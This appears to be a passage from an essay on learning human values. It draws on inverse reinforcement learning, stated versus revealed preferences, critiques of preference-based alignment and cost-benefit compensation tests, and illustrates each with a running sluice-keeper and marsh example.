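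This approach cannot put a price on the herons for people who never visit them, because no market, even an imaginary one, could sell the herons' survival to one resident without supplying it to everyone else. Sugden accepts that such values may be beyond the scope of his method, although surveys may still tell the council something about them. His accounts for the road would include the hunters, the anglers and the owners of houses that might flood, and the council would have to weigh the herons' existence separately.

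## Whether behaviour can identify what a person values

Choices that contradict one another cannot reveal a single ranking, but even consistent choices may not reveal what a person values. A reward function is identifiable if the data, together with the stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. The sluice keeper's logbook may not do this even if he never makes a mistake, because many reward functions would lead him to do the same things. If he makes mistakes of an unknown kind, a machine cannot use the logbook to separate what he wants from how well he pursues it. If the machine assumes the wrong kind of mistake, a longer logbook can make it more confident of a false answer.

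### Many rewards for one rational keeper

Neither doubling every reward nor adding 5 points to every week would change what the keeper does, because his ranking of plans would stay the same.

Reward shaping is harder to notice. It gives each state s a number, Φ(s), and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to the next state, s′, where β is the discount factor:

βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose β is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for a full marsh and 0 for an empty one. Filling the marsh then adds 9 points, but each later week with the marsh full subtracts 1. After discounting, these losses total 9 and cancel the bonus. In general, all plans that start from the same state gain or lose the same total, so the keeper has no reason to act differently.

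The machine can choose wrongly if it uses a different discount factor, perhaps because the council wants quicker results. With a β of 0.5, the later losses add up to only 1, and filling the marsh looks 8 points better than it is. The machine would then fill the marsh even if this caused 5 points of harm.

A machine can also mistake a means for an end. Suppose the houses flood one time in ten when the keeper leaves the gate shut in heavy rain. He might lose 10 points whenever they flood, or 1 point whenever the gate is shut in heavy rain, whether or not a flood follows. His average loss is 1 point either way, so the logbook would look the same. If the council raises the riverbank and the chance of a flood drops to one in a hundred, his average loss falls to 0.1 on the first account but stays at 1 on the second. A machine that had wrongly learned the second account would keep draining the marsh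 for no good reason.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the noisy-choice model is correct and k is known, these two ambiguities are the only ones left. Every reward function that fits the behaviour then ranks all policies in the same order, as long as the river and the discount factor stay the same. If the keeper always acts optimally, we can learn from his logbook which policy is best but usually not how he ranks the rest. An erratic keeper reveals more because he makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so we can infer how much each mistake matters to him from how often he makes it.

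This guarantee no longer holds once the river or the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate measure how differently two reward functions rank policies on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means opposite rankings. Whatever the keeper does, some of the reward functions that fit his behaviour are a distance of 1 apart in the new setting, even if it differs only slightly from the old one. In the shaping example, changing β from 0.9 to 0.89 creates a false bonus of about 9 points if Φ is 100 for a full marsh. A distance of 1 is the worst case, and a machine designed to favour small rewards might never learn a function that produces it.

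### Values and mistakes come as a pair

The keeper's choices at the gate identified only the product of k and the gap in value, which was about 1. Skalse and Abate show that assuming the wrong k does not change the ranking of policies, so this ambiguity is often harmless. But it matters if k varies. Suppose the keeper is alert in spring, with a k of 1, and tired in autumn, with a k of 0.1. If k times the gap is 1 in both seasons, his autumn choice matters ten times as much to him as his spring choice. A machine that assumes a constant k would treat the two as equally important.

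The product is also 1 if k is −1 and the gap is −1. The keeper would then want the gate open, but tend to choose whatever he wants least. Only the assumption that k is positive rules this out.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward function. Observed behaviour therefore does not rule out any reward function without some assumption about the planner.

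One alternative fits especially neatly. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Someone who maximises R behaves exactly like someone who minimises −R. A machine that modelled the keeper as minimising −R would predict every movement of the gate correctly, but if it were then used to help the keeper by maximising −R, it would flood the houses. More observation would not help, because the ambiguity remains even with complete information about what the keeper would do in every situation, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine has.

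Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that writes them out. Any pair that fits can generate the keeper's behaviour with one more short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

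- The keeper wants nothing, and acts as he does regardless.
- He gains a point for whatever he actually does, and always takes the largest immediate gain.
- He loses a point for whatever he actually does, and always takes the largest immediate loss.

A sensible account has to contain more. It might include how far an irrelevant number shifts the price he would pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on the price he would pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, without proving it, that the sensible pair is far from the simplest. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible pair from its reverse, because flipping both signs takes only a few symbols.

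The proof depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest program. But the designer would already need to know the answer. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either.

People nevertheless guess one another's wishes fairly well. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Their result is less bleak in practice than it sounds, because even the weak assumption that the keeper does better than chance by his own standards rules out the exact reversal. That assumption doesn't show which of his choices are mistakes, though. If he buys a pump after seeing an advertisement, the purchase doesn't show whether he wanted a pump or the advertisement overrode what he wanted.

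Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help show what they value. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win his money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These aims are opposites, but either would lead her to call. If we could see that her reasoning used only the cards, we would know that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know what each step of her reasoning referred to, which is hard to establish by looking at a brain.

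### A confident wrong answer

In practice, most machines avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that people make a particular kind of mistake. Suppose the machine starts with equal odds on whether the keeper cares about nests, and predicts a shut gate in 73 per cent of rainy spring weeks if he does and 27 per cent if he doesn't. He does care, but his gauge reads too high, so he keeps opening the gate to prevent floods that are not coming, and shuts it in only 27 per cent of weeks. After ten weeks, with the gate open in seven, the machine puts the probability that he doesn't care about nests at 98 per cent. After a hundred, the odds against his caring exceed a billion billion to one. The logbook is accurate, but the machine gets the wrong answer because it assumes that the keeper knows how high the water is.

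*Human irrationality* (2021) describes an experiment in which a machine used the behaviour of simulated people with various biases to infer what they valued. In one comparison, the machine either knew a person's bias or made the standard assumption that errors were random. Wrongly assuming random errors affected accuracy much more than which bias the person had when the machine knew it. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a better one is more than four steps away. A machine that assumes random errors concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the distant one.

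The machine can also be wrong about which options a person had. If it assumes that the keeper could have shut the gate at night, when he actually had no key, it will take the open gate as a sign of what he wants. Rachel Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that such errors are sometimes catastrophic.

Researchers disagree about how close the assumed model of human behaviour must be to the truth. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that one can construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But it gives conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, and its tests with simulated and human data supported this. If those conditions usually hold, psychologists who improve the model will also make the inferred reward more accurate.

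Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, doubt that the conditions are realistic. One condition is that a single reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions. Scores of 0.01 and −0.01 for filling a marsh are close together, but maximising them leads to opposite decisions about whether to fill it.

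Skalse and Abate find that even a tiny error about the discount factor or about how the river works can lead the machine to a reward function that is, by their own measure, almost unrelated to the true one. Estimates of how heavily people discount the future vary a good deal, so errors about the discount factor are likely. Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small errors in recording behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking, but the proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent to everything. If the keeper shuts the gate 50.1 per cent of the time, a slight miscount could reverse his apparent preference, but he would lose little from the mistake.

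These theorems concern what a machine can guarantee, and they do not show how large its errors would usually be. More encouragingly, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* also shows that if the keeper takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, a machine that uses the noisy-choice model will learn which policy is best, whatever the pattern of his errors. The machine must still be right about the river and the discount factor. The result does not cover the faulty gauge, because the gauge makes the wrong action his most common one.

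The wrong reward can do a lot of harm when the machine is meant to outperform the keeper or when conditions change, though it does little harm if the machine only copies him. Accurate predictions of the old logbook are therefore weak evidence that the machine would act well in his place.

### More rivers and a fixed zero

One remedy is to observe the keeper under different conditions. After the council raises the riverbank, a keeper who dislikes floods will leave the gate shut more often in heavy rain, but one who dislikes a shut gate will not. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh argued in 2016 that seeing optimal behaviour under every possible set of conditions would remove this ambiguity, apart from harmless changes of scale. In 2021, Haoyang Cao and colleagues showed that combining several environments also reduces it when people's choices are noisy. But these methods assume that the keeper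 wants the same things everywhere and that the machine has a correct model of how his wants lead to actions. The second assumption matters because someone who consistently minimised −R would act just like a maximiser of R on every river.

Another remedy is to fix part of the reward in advance. Economists often set the value of doing nothing to zero in every state. In the shaping example, the shaped reward for leaving the gate alone is 0 when the marsh is empty but −1 when it is full, so this rule excludes it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the idea to fixing other quantities, such as a known average reward in each state. These could come from separate data, such as past outcomes under standard care in medicine. In a test with 20 possible actions, adding such outcome data improved the recovered reward.

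Even a false anchor yields a single answer. If the keeper gets 2 points a week of enjoyment from looking at a full marsh, doing nothing there is not worth zero to him. The error would not affect comparisons between policies on the old river, but it could mislead the machine once the pump arrives. Similarly, if the assumed model of how the keeper chooses is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it may not be his.

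### Building in the bias, or bounding it

Researchers can also put known biases into the model. Owain Evans and colleagues built machines that estimate both how short-sighted a person is and what the person wants. Others have allowed for attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate report that one empirical comparison found that wrong models of behaviour can produce large errors, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. This approach works only if the list of possible biases contains the right one, so a machine that allows for impatience and fear of risk would still misjudge what a keeper with a faulty gauge wants.

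In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result, and keep every reward function that is consistent with all those limits. They don't need to specify what form people's mistakes take.

Suppose Ann's way of running the gate scores 10 for dry houses and 4 for nests, and Ben's scores 4 and 10. A third way, which neither has tried, would score 8 on both. If houses have a weight of w and nests a weight of 1 − w, the totals are:

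Ann: 4 + 6w  
Ben: 10 − 6w  
Third way: 8

If Ann and Ben are both within 2 points of the best, Ann's record means that w is at least one third, and Ben's means that it is at most two thirds. The third way is at least as good as the others for every weight in that range, so the machine can find the best policy without seeing it or knowing the exact weight. Kim and colleagues prove general results of this kind and show that adding another person can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. Their experiments with a simple grid world and with language models agreed with the theory.

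The analyst still has to set the limits correctly. If the true weight is 0.4, Ann falls 1.6 points short, so an analyst who assumed that Ann and Ben each fell at most 1 point short would rule out the true weight and conclude that it was exactly one half. A limit of 4 points would be safer, but it would allow any weight from one sixth to five sixths, so either Ann's way or Ben's might be best. The general method also never rules out a reward that is the same everywhere, because any behaviour is optimal under such a reward. Researchers then need a further rule to choose among the rewards that remain.

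### People who are still learning what they like

The methods so far mostly treat a person's behaviour as fixed, but a new keeper may still be learning what works, and a new birdwatcher may not yet know which birds she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. A recommendation system that treated her early choices as settled preferences would infer the wrong tastes.

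They first consider a viewer whose choices improve until, on average, she loses almost nothing compared with picking her favourite genre every time. A system that assumes her latest choice is her favourite will do nearly as well as she does. But no system can reliably learn how much she likes the other genres, because once she has settled on thrillers, she behaves the same way whether she likes documentaries nearly as much or can't stand them.

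The system can learn more if she keeps choosing a little randomly, picking better films more often, and her estimates of what she enjoys become accurate over time. If the system also knows how random her choices are, it can then infer how much she likes each kind of film relative to the others from how often she chooses it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for one measure of error and conjecture similar results for two others.

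Both results assume that she has a fixed taste and eventually discovers it. If she comes to like thrillers because the system keeps recommending them, her later choices partly reflect the system's influence. The theory also doesn't cover a person who never notices her mistakes, since her choices need not improve.

### Who decides what is a mistake

Economists who try to subtract mistakes from choices face much the same problem. They divide behaviour into what someone wants and what goes wrong, as a machine learning researcher does by adding a bias to the planner and attributing the rest to the reward. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object more radically to this method, which is called preference purification, because they doubt that a complete preference always lies beneath the mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even when there is one.

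The oldest version of revealed preference avoids having to separate preferences from mistakes by assuming that people make no mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this is often a reasonable approximation, but point out that failing to reach a goal does not show that a person wanted to fail. Asking people which of their choices are mistakes does not fully solve the problem either. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers to Allais's lottery problem were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

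Some mistakes can be established without inferring anything from a person's choices. If the council tests the keeper's gauge against a measuring pole and finds it wrong, then he was wrong about the water, whatever he wanted. It is harder to establish a mistake if he also puts off repairing the gate every year until the last dry day. He may be weak-willed, or he may prefer to keep his summer afternoons free and accept the risk. Measuring the river can't settle which is true, but a machine that schedules the repairs must treat the delay as either a fault or a preference.

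## Whether a machine should go by what people say or what they do

The simplest way to learn why the keeper puts off repairing the gate is to ask him. He might answer that he means to do it every June and is annoyed with himself every September, which would make the delay look like a failing. But he may be saying so only because an engineer is asking, and for twenty years he has left the job until the last dry day. A machine that schedules the repairs must choose between the date he says he intends and the date he usually keeps.

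### Instructions and past choices

People who hand a task to an AI agent, a program that acts on their behalf, face a similar problem. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover because she did not think to rule it out. Ellis and Huang (2026) use this example in *Should I State or Should I Show?* to introduce an experiment on whether an agent does better with a person's instructions or with a record of her choices.

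In the experiment, 267 adults in the United States each first made 13 choices between two lotteries. Two of the pairs were easy, five were hard, and six were variations on Allais's problem. For instance, a participant might choose between a sum for certain and an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, and then between a 25 per cent chance of the first sum and a 20 per cent chance of the second. The second choice only divides both probabilities by four, but many people switch from one sum to the other, as they do in Allais's original problem.

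The participants then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Ellis and Huang gave the choices to one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another, and had each copy predict what the participant would pick in 13 new but similar pairs. The participants made these later choices themselves, without knowing that they would be the benchmark. Their bonus might depend on what either agent chose, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

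| What the agent knew about the participant | Share of later choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that a language model wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 74 and 71 per cent is statistically significant but small, at less than half a question in 13. It is larger relative to what each method added, because an agent that knew nothing about the person could match 65 per cent. The choices added nine points to that baseline and the instructions only six. Two choices from the hard pairs or the Allais-type pairs were enough to do as well as the instructions. A standard economic model with random errors, fitted to the same 13 choices, matched 75 per cent, so the language model had no special advantage in learning from choices.

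Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to what people left out of their instructions. The participants wrote 239 characters on average and often used words like "highest" and "chance". The language model wrote 1,546 characters and used "expected" and "value" much more, and its instructions worked about as well as the choices themselves. So words can convey what the choices convey. But the model wrote its instructions by studying the choices, so the result does not show that the participants could have described themselves as well.

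The results also varied widely between people. The choices were the better guide for 46 per cent of participants and the instructions for 28 per cent, and the two did equally well for the rest. For the quarter of participants whose choices never showed an Allais-type reversal, in either direction, the two agents did about equally well. With each additional reversal, out of a possible four, the match was 4.1 points lower for instructions but only 2.6 points lower for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show these reversals have more to explain. Someone who values gambles by their average utility need only describe how she feels about risk, whereas someone who also treats certainty as special has to describe that too.

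The participants were bad at deciding for themselves which agent to use. Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two agents to choose for them. Where one agent was better, 56 per cent picked it, which is not significantly more than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Those who picked the agent with their instructions thought it was more accurate, but on average it was less accurate.

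The results were similar with a different model, GPT-5.4, except when an agent had both a person's instructions and her history and the two conflicted. Claude then followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 49 per cent. A person's choice of supplier may therefore determine which one the agent follows, without her knowing that they conflict.

### When later choices are the yardstick

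The agents scored a point whenever they matched a participant's later choice, so the experiment measures prediction, not welfare. Suppose a participant writes "always take the higher average" because she thinks that is wise, but sometimes goes for a big prize instead. An agent that has learned from her past choices gains a point by repeating her mistake, while one that follows her instructions misses the point by avoiding it.

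This matters most for the people with many Allais-type reversals, for whom the choices had the greatest advantage. If those reversals express a considered attitude to certainty, the agent with the choices represented these people's preferences more accurately. If they are errors, as economists who try to purify preferences assume, the agent only copied the errors more accurately, and the scores would be the same. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when what people say differs from what they do, perhaps because they are impatient or want to look good, it may be unclear what they truly prefer.

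People often switch their choice when they see the same pair of lotteries twice, so neither agent could have come close to a perfect score. The setting also favoured going by what people do, because nobody choosing between lotteries on a screen is acting on a craving.

### Posts that people read and posts that they want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. Her host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she is hoping that somebody will take it away. They then imagine a social media platform in the host's position. Its only goal is to make users happy, not to earn advertising revenue, but it can observe only how long they stay.

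In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, there is a probability q that her reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to her. But there is also a probability p that a post appeals to her impulsive self, and she then reads the next one automatically. On these assumptions, the average number of posts she reads is

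1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term is the number of posts she wants, and the second is the number she reads after she has had enough. Suppose she wants four posts on average, each worth 2 to her, and reading any post takes time that would be worth 1 to her if spent on something else. If half of all posts draw her on to the next, she reads five on average, for a net benefit of 3. Now suppose the platform tries two redesigns. If it makes posts more gripping, so that three-quarters of them draw her on, she reads seven and her net benefit falls to 1. If it instead makes the site more useful, so that she wants six posts, she also reads seven, but her net benefit rises to 5.

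The platform sees the same rise from five posts to seven in both cases. If it showed more of the gripping posts until nine in ten posts kept her reading, a visit would leave her 5 worse off. Her reflective self would foresee this and stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts. The usual assumption that people's errors are random would not help the platform, because her errors all lengthen the visit.

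They assume, however, that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Sugden would not accept that, since he would count whatever a drinker would pay in the bar. Even on their account, the impulsive self is not always a bad guide, because a guest who keeps eating salad may be glad of a refill. The platform needs some other evidence to tell whether its content is more like salad or chips.

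One way to get evidence is to ask people. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The ranking relied on predictions of whether people would do things such as reply to a post or linger on it. The users then answered questions about every post, in random order, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

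Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with its ranking than with the most recent posts first, so judged by their behaviour, they preferred the ranking. But Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Those posts were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left users feeling worse about their political opponents. Across all posts, the ranking raised the level of anger in them by almost half a standard deviation, a measure of how much posts usually differ.

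Milli and colleagues also assembled a third set from the posts each user said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but perhaps more of what users already agreed with, so following people's stated wishes could have a drawback of its own. Nobody used Twitter with this third ranking, and some people may have told the researchers that they wanted better posts than the ones they enjoy.

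The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they asked people to say different things. Ellis and Huang's participants had to describe in advance how to handle lotteries they had not seen, while the Twitter users only had to judge one post at a time. Someone may be unable to write down a rule for good posts but still recognise a good post. Chatbot developers rely on this when they ask people which of two answers is better, so a machine can go by what people say rather than what they do without relying on written instructions.

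### Allowing a neutral answer

The gap between what people say and what they do also depends on whether researchers let them say that they have no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using 24 language models instead of people. The researchers asked each model which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, was more important, and what to do in some 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflicted. They then compared the rankings of 16 values that the two sets of answers produced.

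When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation between the rankings varied widely, and for one large model it was about 0.2. Letting that model answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing values raised the correlation to about 0.7, because its weakest preferences no longer counted. But when the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models gave almost only neutral answers. Their rankings were therefore based on very few answers, so the fall does not show that the models contradicted themselves.

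Ellis and Huang's participants had to choose a lottery from every pair. If some participants did not care which lottery they got, the agents lost points for failing to predict choices that reflected no preference.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Some critics think that going by what people say and going by what they do share a larger problem, because both treat people's preferences as what a machine should learn. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues call this the "preferentist" approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). In its usual form, it holds that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that a machine serves someone well by satisfying their preferences.

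Their main objection is close to Lenman's complaint about surveys, that a preference leaves out the reason for it. If the birdwatcher wants the gate shut in April because herons are nesting, she will stop caring once the herons move to another pool, but a machine that has learned only her preference will keep shutting the gate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to learn the ideas that people reason with, such as health, beauty or honesty. Philosophers call these thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate a thing. "Better" is a thin concept because it evaluates a thing without describing it.

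Suppose the keeper has promised the anglers a full marsh by May. A reward function that depends only on today's water level cannot give the promise any weight unless the description of the state includes it. Because a reward function gives each option a single score, it also cannot represent a person's inability to rank two options.

Preferences also change, sometimes because of what a machine recommends. One remedy is to aim for what a person would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for someone who is still learning about the world or herself. But this remedy gives no guidance when her values themselves change, because neither the old values nor the new ones have to be based on a mistake.

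They accept reward functions for some purposes. People buying groceries or planning a trip are usually willing to trade cost against quality, and a score can represent that well enough.

The approach they criticise is common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. But they searched for papers that cited four influential studies of training with human feedback, so high percentages were to be expected, and the sample stops in 2024. The people who classified the papers agreed fairly well about whether a paper relied on preferences, but only about half the time about whether its picture of values was thick or thin. The counts also don't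 measure how well the approach works, and one of the four influential studies states that its method captures the preferences of a particular group and not human values in general.

### In defence of preferences

A defender of relying on preferences can point out that people's choices provide evidence of them. Ellis and Huang could score their agents because anyone can check which lottery a participant chose. Nobody has a comparable way to score an agent on whether it understood the participant's idea of prudence. A theory that nobody can test may be richer than one that fails a test, but it is not obviously safer to build into a machine.

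A machine that goes by the keeper's preferences also leaves him to judge which of his wishes are worthy. It can still take his moral views into account, because people can prefer an outcome out of duty as well as self-interest.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, concede that a utility function can include concern for others, but argue that it misrepresents what people are doing. Someone who bows in greeting is showing respect, and a model that assigns her a small reward for bowing leaves that out. If she moves to a country where people shake hands, a machine must represent why she bowed in order to predict what she will want to do.

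The defender could reply by scoring respect instead of bows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see considerable merit in this, but they doubt that a simple feature can capture respect, or that people always have a rate at which they would trade it for something else. This leaves a much narrower disagreement than the word "preferentist" suggests.

Preferences that come from addiction or pressure are harder to defend. Edelman and colleagues object that every method of correcting preferences for bias, or of setting some choices aside, relies on a judgement about what is good for people, which the preferences themselves do not supply. They are right, but their own proposal relies on such a judgement too. They favour "thick models of value", which restrict in advance what can count as a value. In one version, a value must be part of living well and not just a means to it, which rules out acquiring wealth.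 The machine would then not count getting rich among a resident's values, even if she thought it was the point of her life.

### What the alternatives would go by

The keeper's repairs are a useful test of these alternatives, because each needs some kind of data about him and some way to choose between June and September.

Many developers now write values down in plain language and rely on a language model to interpret them, so the only data are a text. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a system instructed to be helpful and a student who wants the answers to a take-home exam. The instructions do not specify whether helping her means giving her the answers or making her learn. Similarly, a rule to respect the keeper's wishes and keep the town safe would leave the date to the model's interpretation.

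A machine that aimed for informed preferences would use what he says, what he does and a guess about what he has overlooked. It might predict what he would choose after seeing how often a September repair had run into the first storm. That prediction would be enough if he would clearly prefer one option, but his choice could also depend on which storms the machine showed him.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of decisions. A person first judges the options by each concern separately, then weighs the concerns against one another as far as she can, and then acts. Past choices may not be enough to reconstruct the first two stages, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also use what language models have learned about how people use words like "safe". If the keeper can't weigh his summer afternoons against the risk of a flood, the three-stage model leaves the two dates unranked.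 A good assistant would then explain what is at stake and let him decide.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the idea of a good assistant further, and would make it the standard for a general-purpose machine in place of anyone's preferences. The machine would learn from people's judgements of how such an assistant ought to behave. Developers already collect many such judgements, since people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge how helpful or harmless the answers are, not which ones they would enjoy. The keeper's wishes would still count, but the assistant might refuse to help him delay if the families by the river were in danger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have everyone affected negotiate where that limit lies.

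Edelman and colleagues would start with interviews. They describe a method, developed by Oliver Klingefjord and others, in which a language model asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, such as whether a reply was kind or supportive. A survey of preferences would have recorded which advice they favoured, and a request for principles might have produced slogans. When two values conflict, the aim is to find a broader one that explains when each should come first. Respect for the person one is talking to, for example, might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

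The keeper might tell such an interviewer that he keeps his summers free for his grandchildren, who live by the river. Looking after them gives him a reason both to keep his afternoons free and to have the gate mended early, so he might be happy for the council to pay somebody else to mend it in June. Nobody would have guessed that from his logbook or his apology to the engineer.

But a broader value may not always exist, and two people may settle on different ones. Edelman and colleagues also warn that after a long conversation with a language model, it is hard to distinguish what a person thinks from what she accepted at the model's suggestion. Their interviews run the same risk. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Researchers could compare such a model with one that learns from choices by asking people some months later whether they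 were glad of what the machine had done. That would use people's statements as the standard, whereas Ellis and Huang used their behaviour.

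## Whether individual amounts can be added into a social ordering

The marsh can have only one water level at a time, and a thousand households care what it is, so understanding the sluice keeper isn't enough to choose the level, however well a machine does it. Even if every household had a complete and consistent ranking of the possible levels and stated its amounts truthfully, the council would still need a rule for combining a thousand rankings into one.

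### The compensation test

The usual rule is the Kaldor-Hicks test, which the road passed in the consultants' figures. A change passes Kaldor's half if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, and Hicks's half if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give up the change. Adler explains in *Incommensurability and cost-benefit analysis* that the test dates from a time when economists thought it impossible to compare one person's welfare with another's. The test avoids that comparison and does not require the winners to pay anything. Defenders add that most people will win from some projects and lose from others, so a council that always picks the larger total should leave nearly everyone ahead. This argument assumes that the same people do not lose every time.

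Adler objects that being able to compensate people for a loss does not justify imposing it if nobody actually pays them. Similarly, being able to afford a neighbour's car does not justify taking it without paying.

### Who starts with the right

Suppose a developer wants to build on the marsh. The table gives the amounts in thousands of dollars.

| | Would pay to get their way | Would need to give way |
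|---|---|---|
| Developer | 60 | 70 |
| Residents | 40 | 100 |

Whether the developer builds on the marsh depends on who holds the right to it at the start. If the residents have a right to the marsh, the developer would pay them up to 60 for it, but they would need at least 100, so the marsh stays. If the developer has a right to build, the residents would pay up to 40 to prevent it, but the developer would need at least 70, so the developer builds. The amounts are the same in both cases, and each side's two amounts can come from a single consistent ranking.

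The two halves of the test also give conflicting results. Building fails Kaldor's half, because 60 is less than 100, but passes Hicks's half, because 40 is less than 70. An analyst who compares what each side would pay will favour building, by 60 to 40, while one who compares what each side would accept will favour the marsh, by 100 to 70. Neither comparison matches any legal position, since the two sides can't both hold the right or both lack it.

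The White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, wrote in 2023 that the two measures "differ in who starts with the good or service", and declined to tell agencies which to prefer. Schmid (2004), in *Economic Analysis and Efficiency in Public Expenditure*, compares the rules of cost-benefit analysis to property rights, because choosing the rules, like assigning rights, means choosing between people's conflicting interests. He recounts that the economist E. J. Mishan once wanted every project to pass on both measures. Neither building on the marsh nor saving it would pass both, so the council would have to decide politically. Mishan later largely gave up trying to rank projects independently of politics.

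### When compensation changes prices

In the developer's case, neither change passes Kaldor's half of the test. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that, in other cases, a change and its reversal can both pass.

Suppose an undrained marsh gives an angler two baskets of fish and a farmer one sack of grain. If the council drains half the marsh for crops, the angler will have one basket and the farmer will have two sacks. Each would most like one basket and one sack. Failing that, the angler prefers two baskets to one, and the farmer prefers two sacks to one.

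Draining the marsh passes Kaldor's test because the farmer could give the angler one of his two sacks. She would then have one sack and one basket instead of two baskets, and he would still have the one sack he started with. Now suppose the council drains the marsh and the farmer gives her nothing. Restoring it also passes, because she could then give him her second basket. He would have one sack and one basket instead of two sacks, and she would still have one basket. A council that followed Kaldor's test would therefore keep draining and restoring the marsh.

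The whole marsh yields more fish and the half marsh more grain, so comparing the totals requires a price of fish in terms of grain, and that price depends on who has what. Before the draining, the angler has plenty of fish and would trade a basket of it for a sack of grain, while afterwards the farmer has plenty of grain and would make the opposite trade. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. Under that rule, neither draining the marsh nor restoring it qualifies, so the council gets no advice.

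Analysts rarely check whether compensation is possible. They add up the amounts and assume that a positive total means it is. In 1974 Robin Boadway showed that this assumption can be false. Suppose the angler has 100 baskets of fish and 25 sacks, and her satisfaction depends on the number of baskets times the number of sacks. The farmer has 175 sacks and never eats fish. The government takes 75 sacks from him and gives them to her. A sack costs a dollar throughout. Since nobody else wants fish, the price of a basket settles at the level where she is content to keep all 100. That price is 25 cents before the transfer and a dollar after it.

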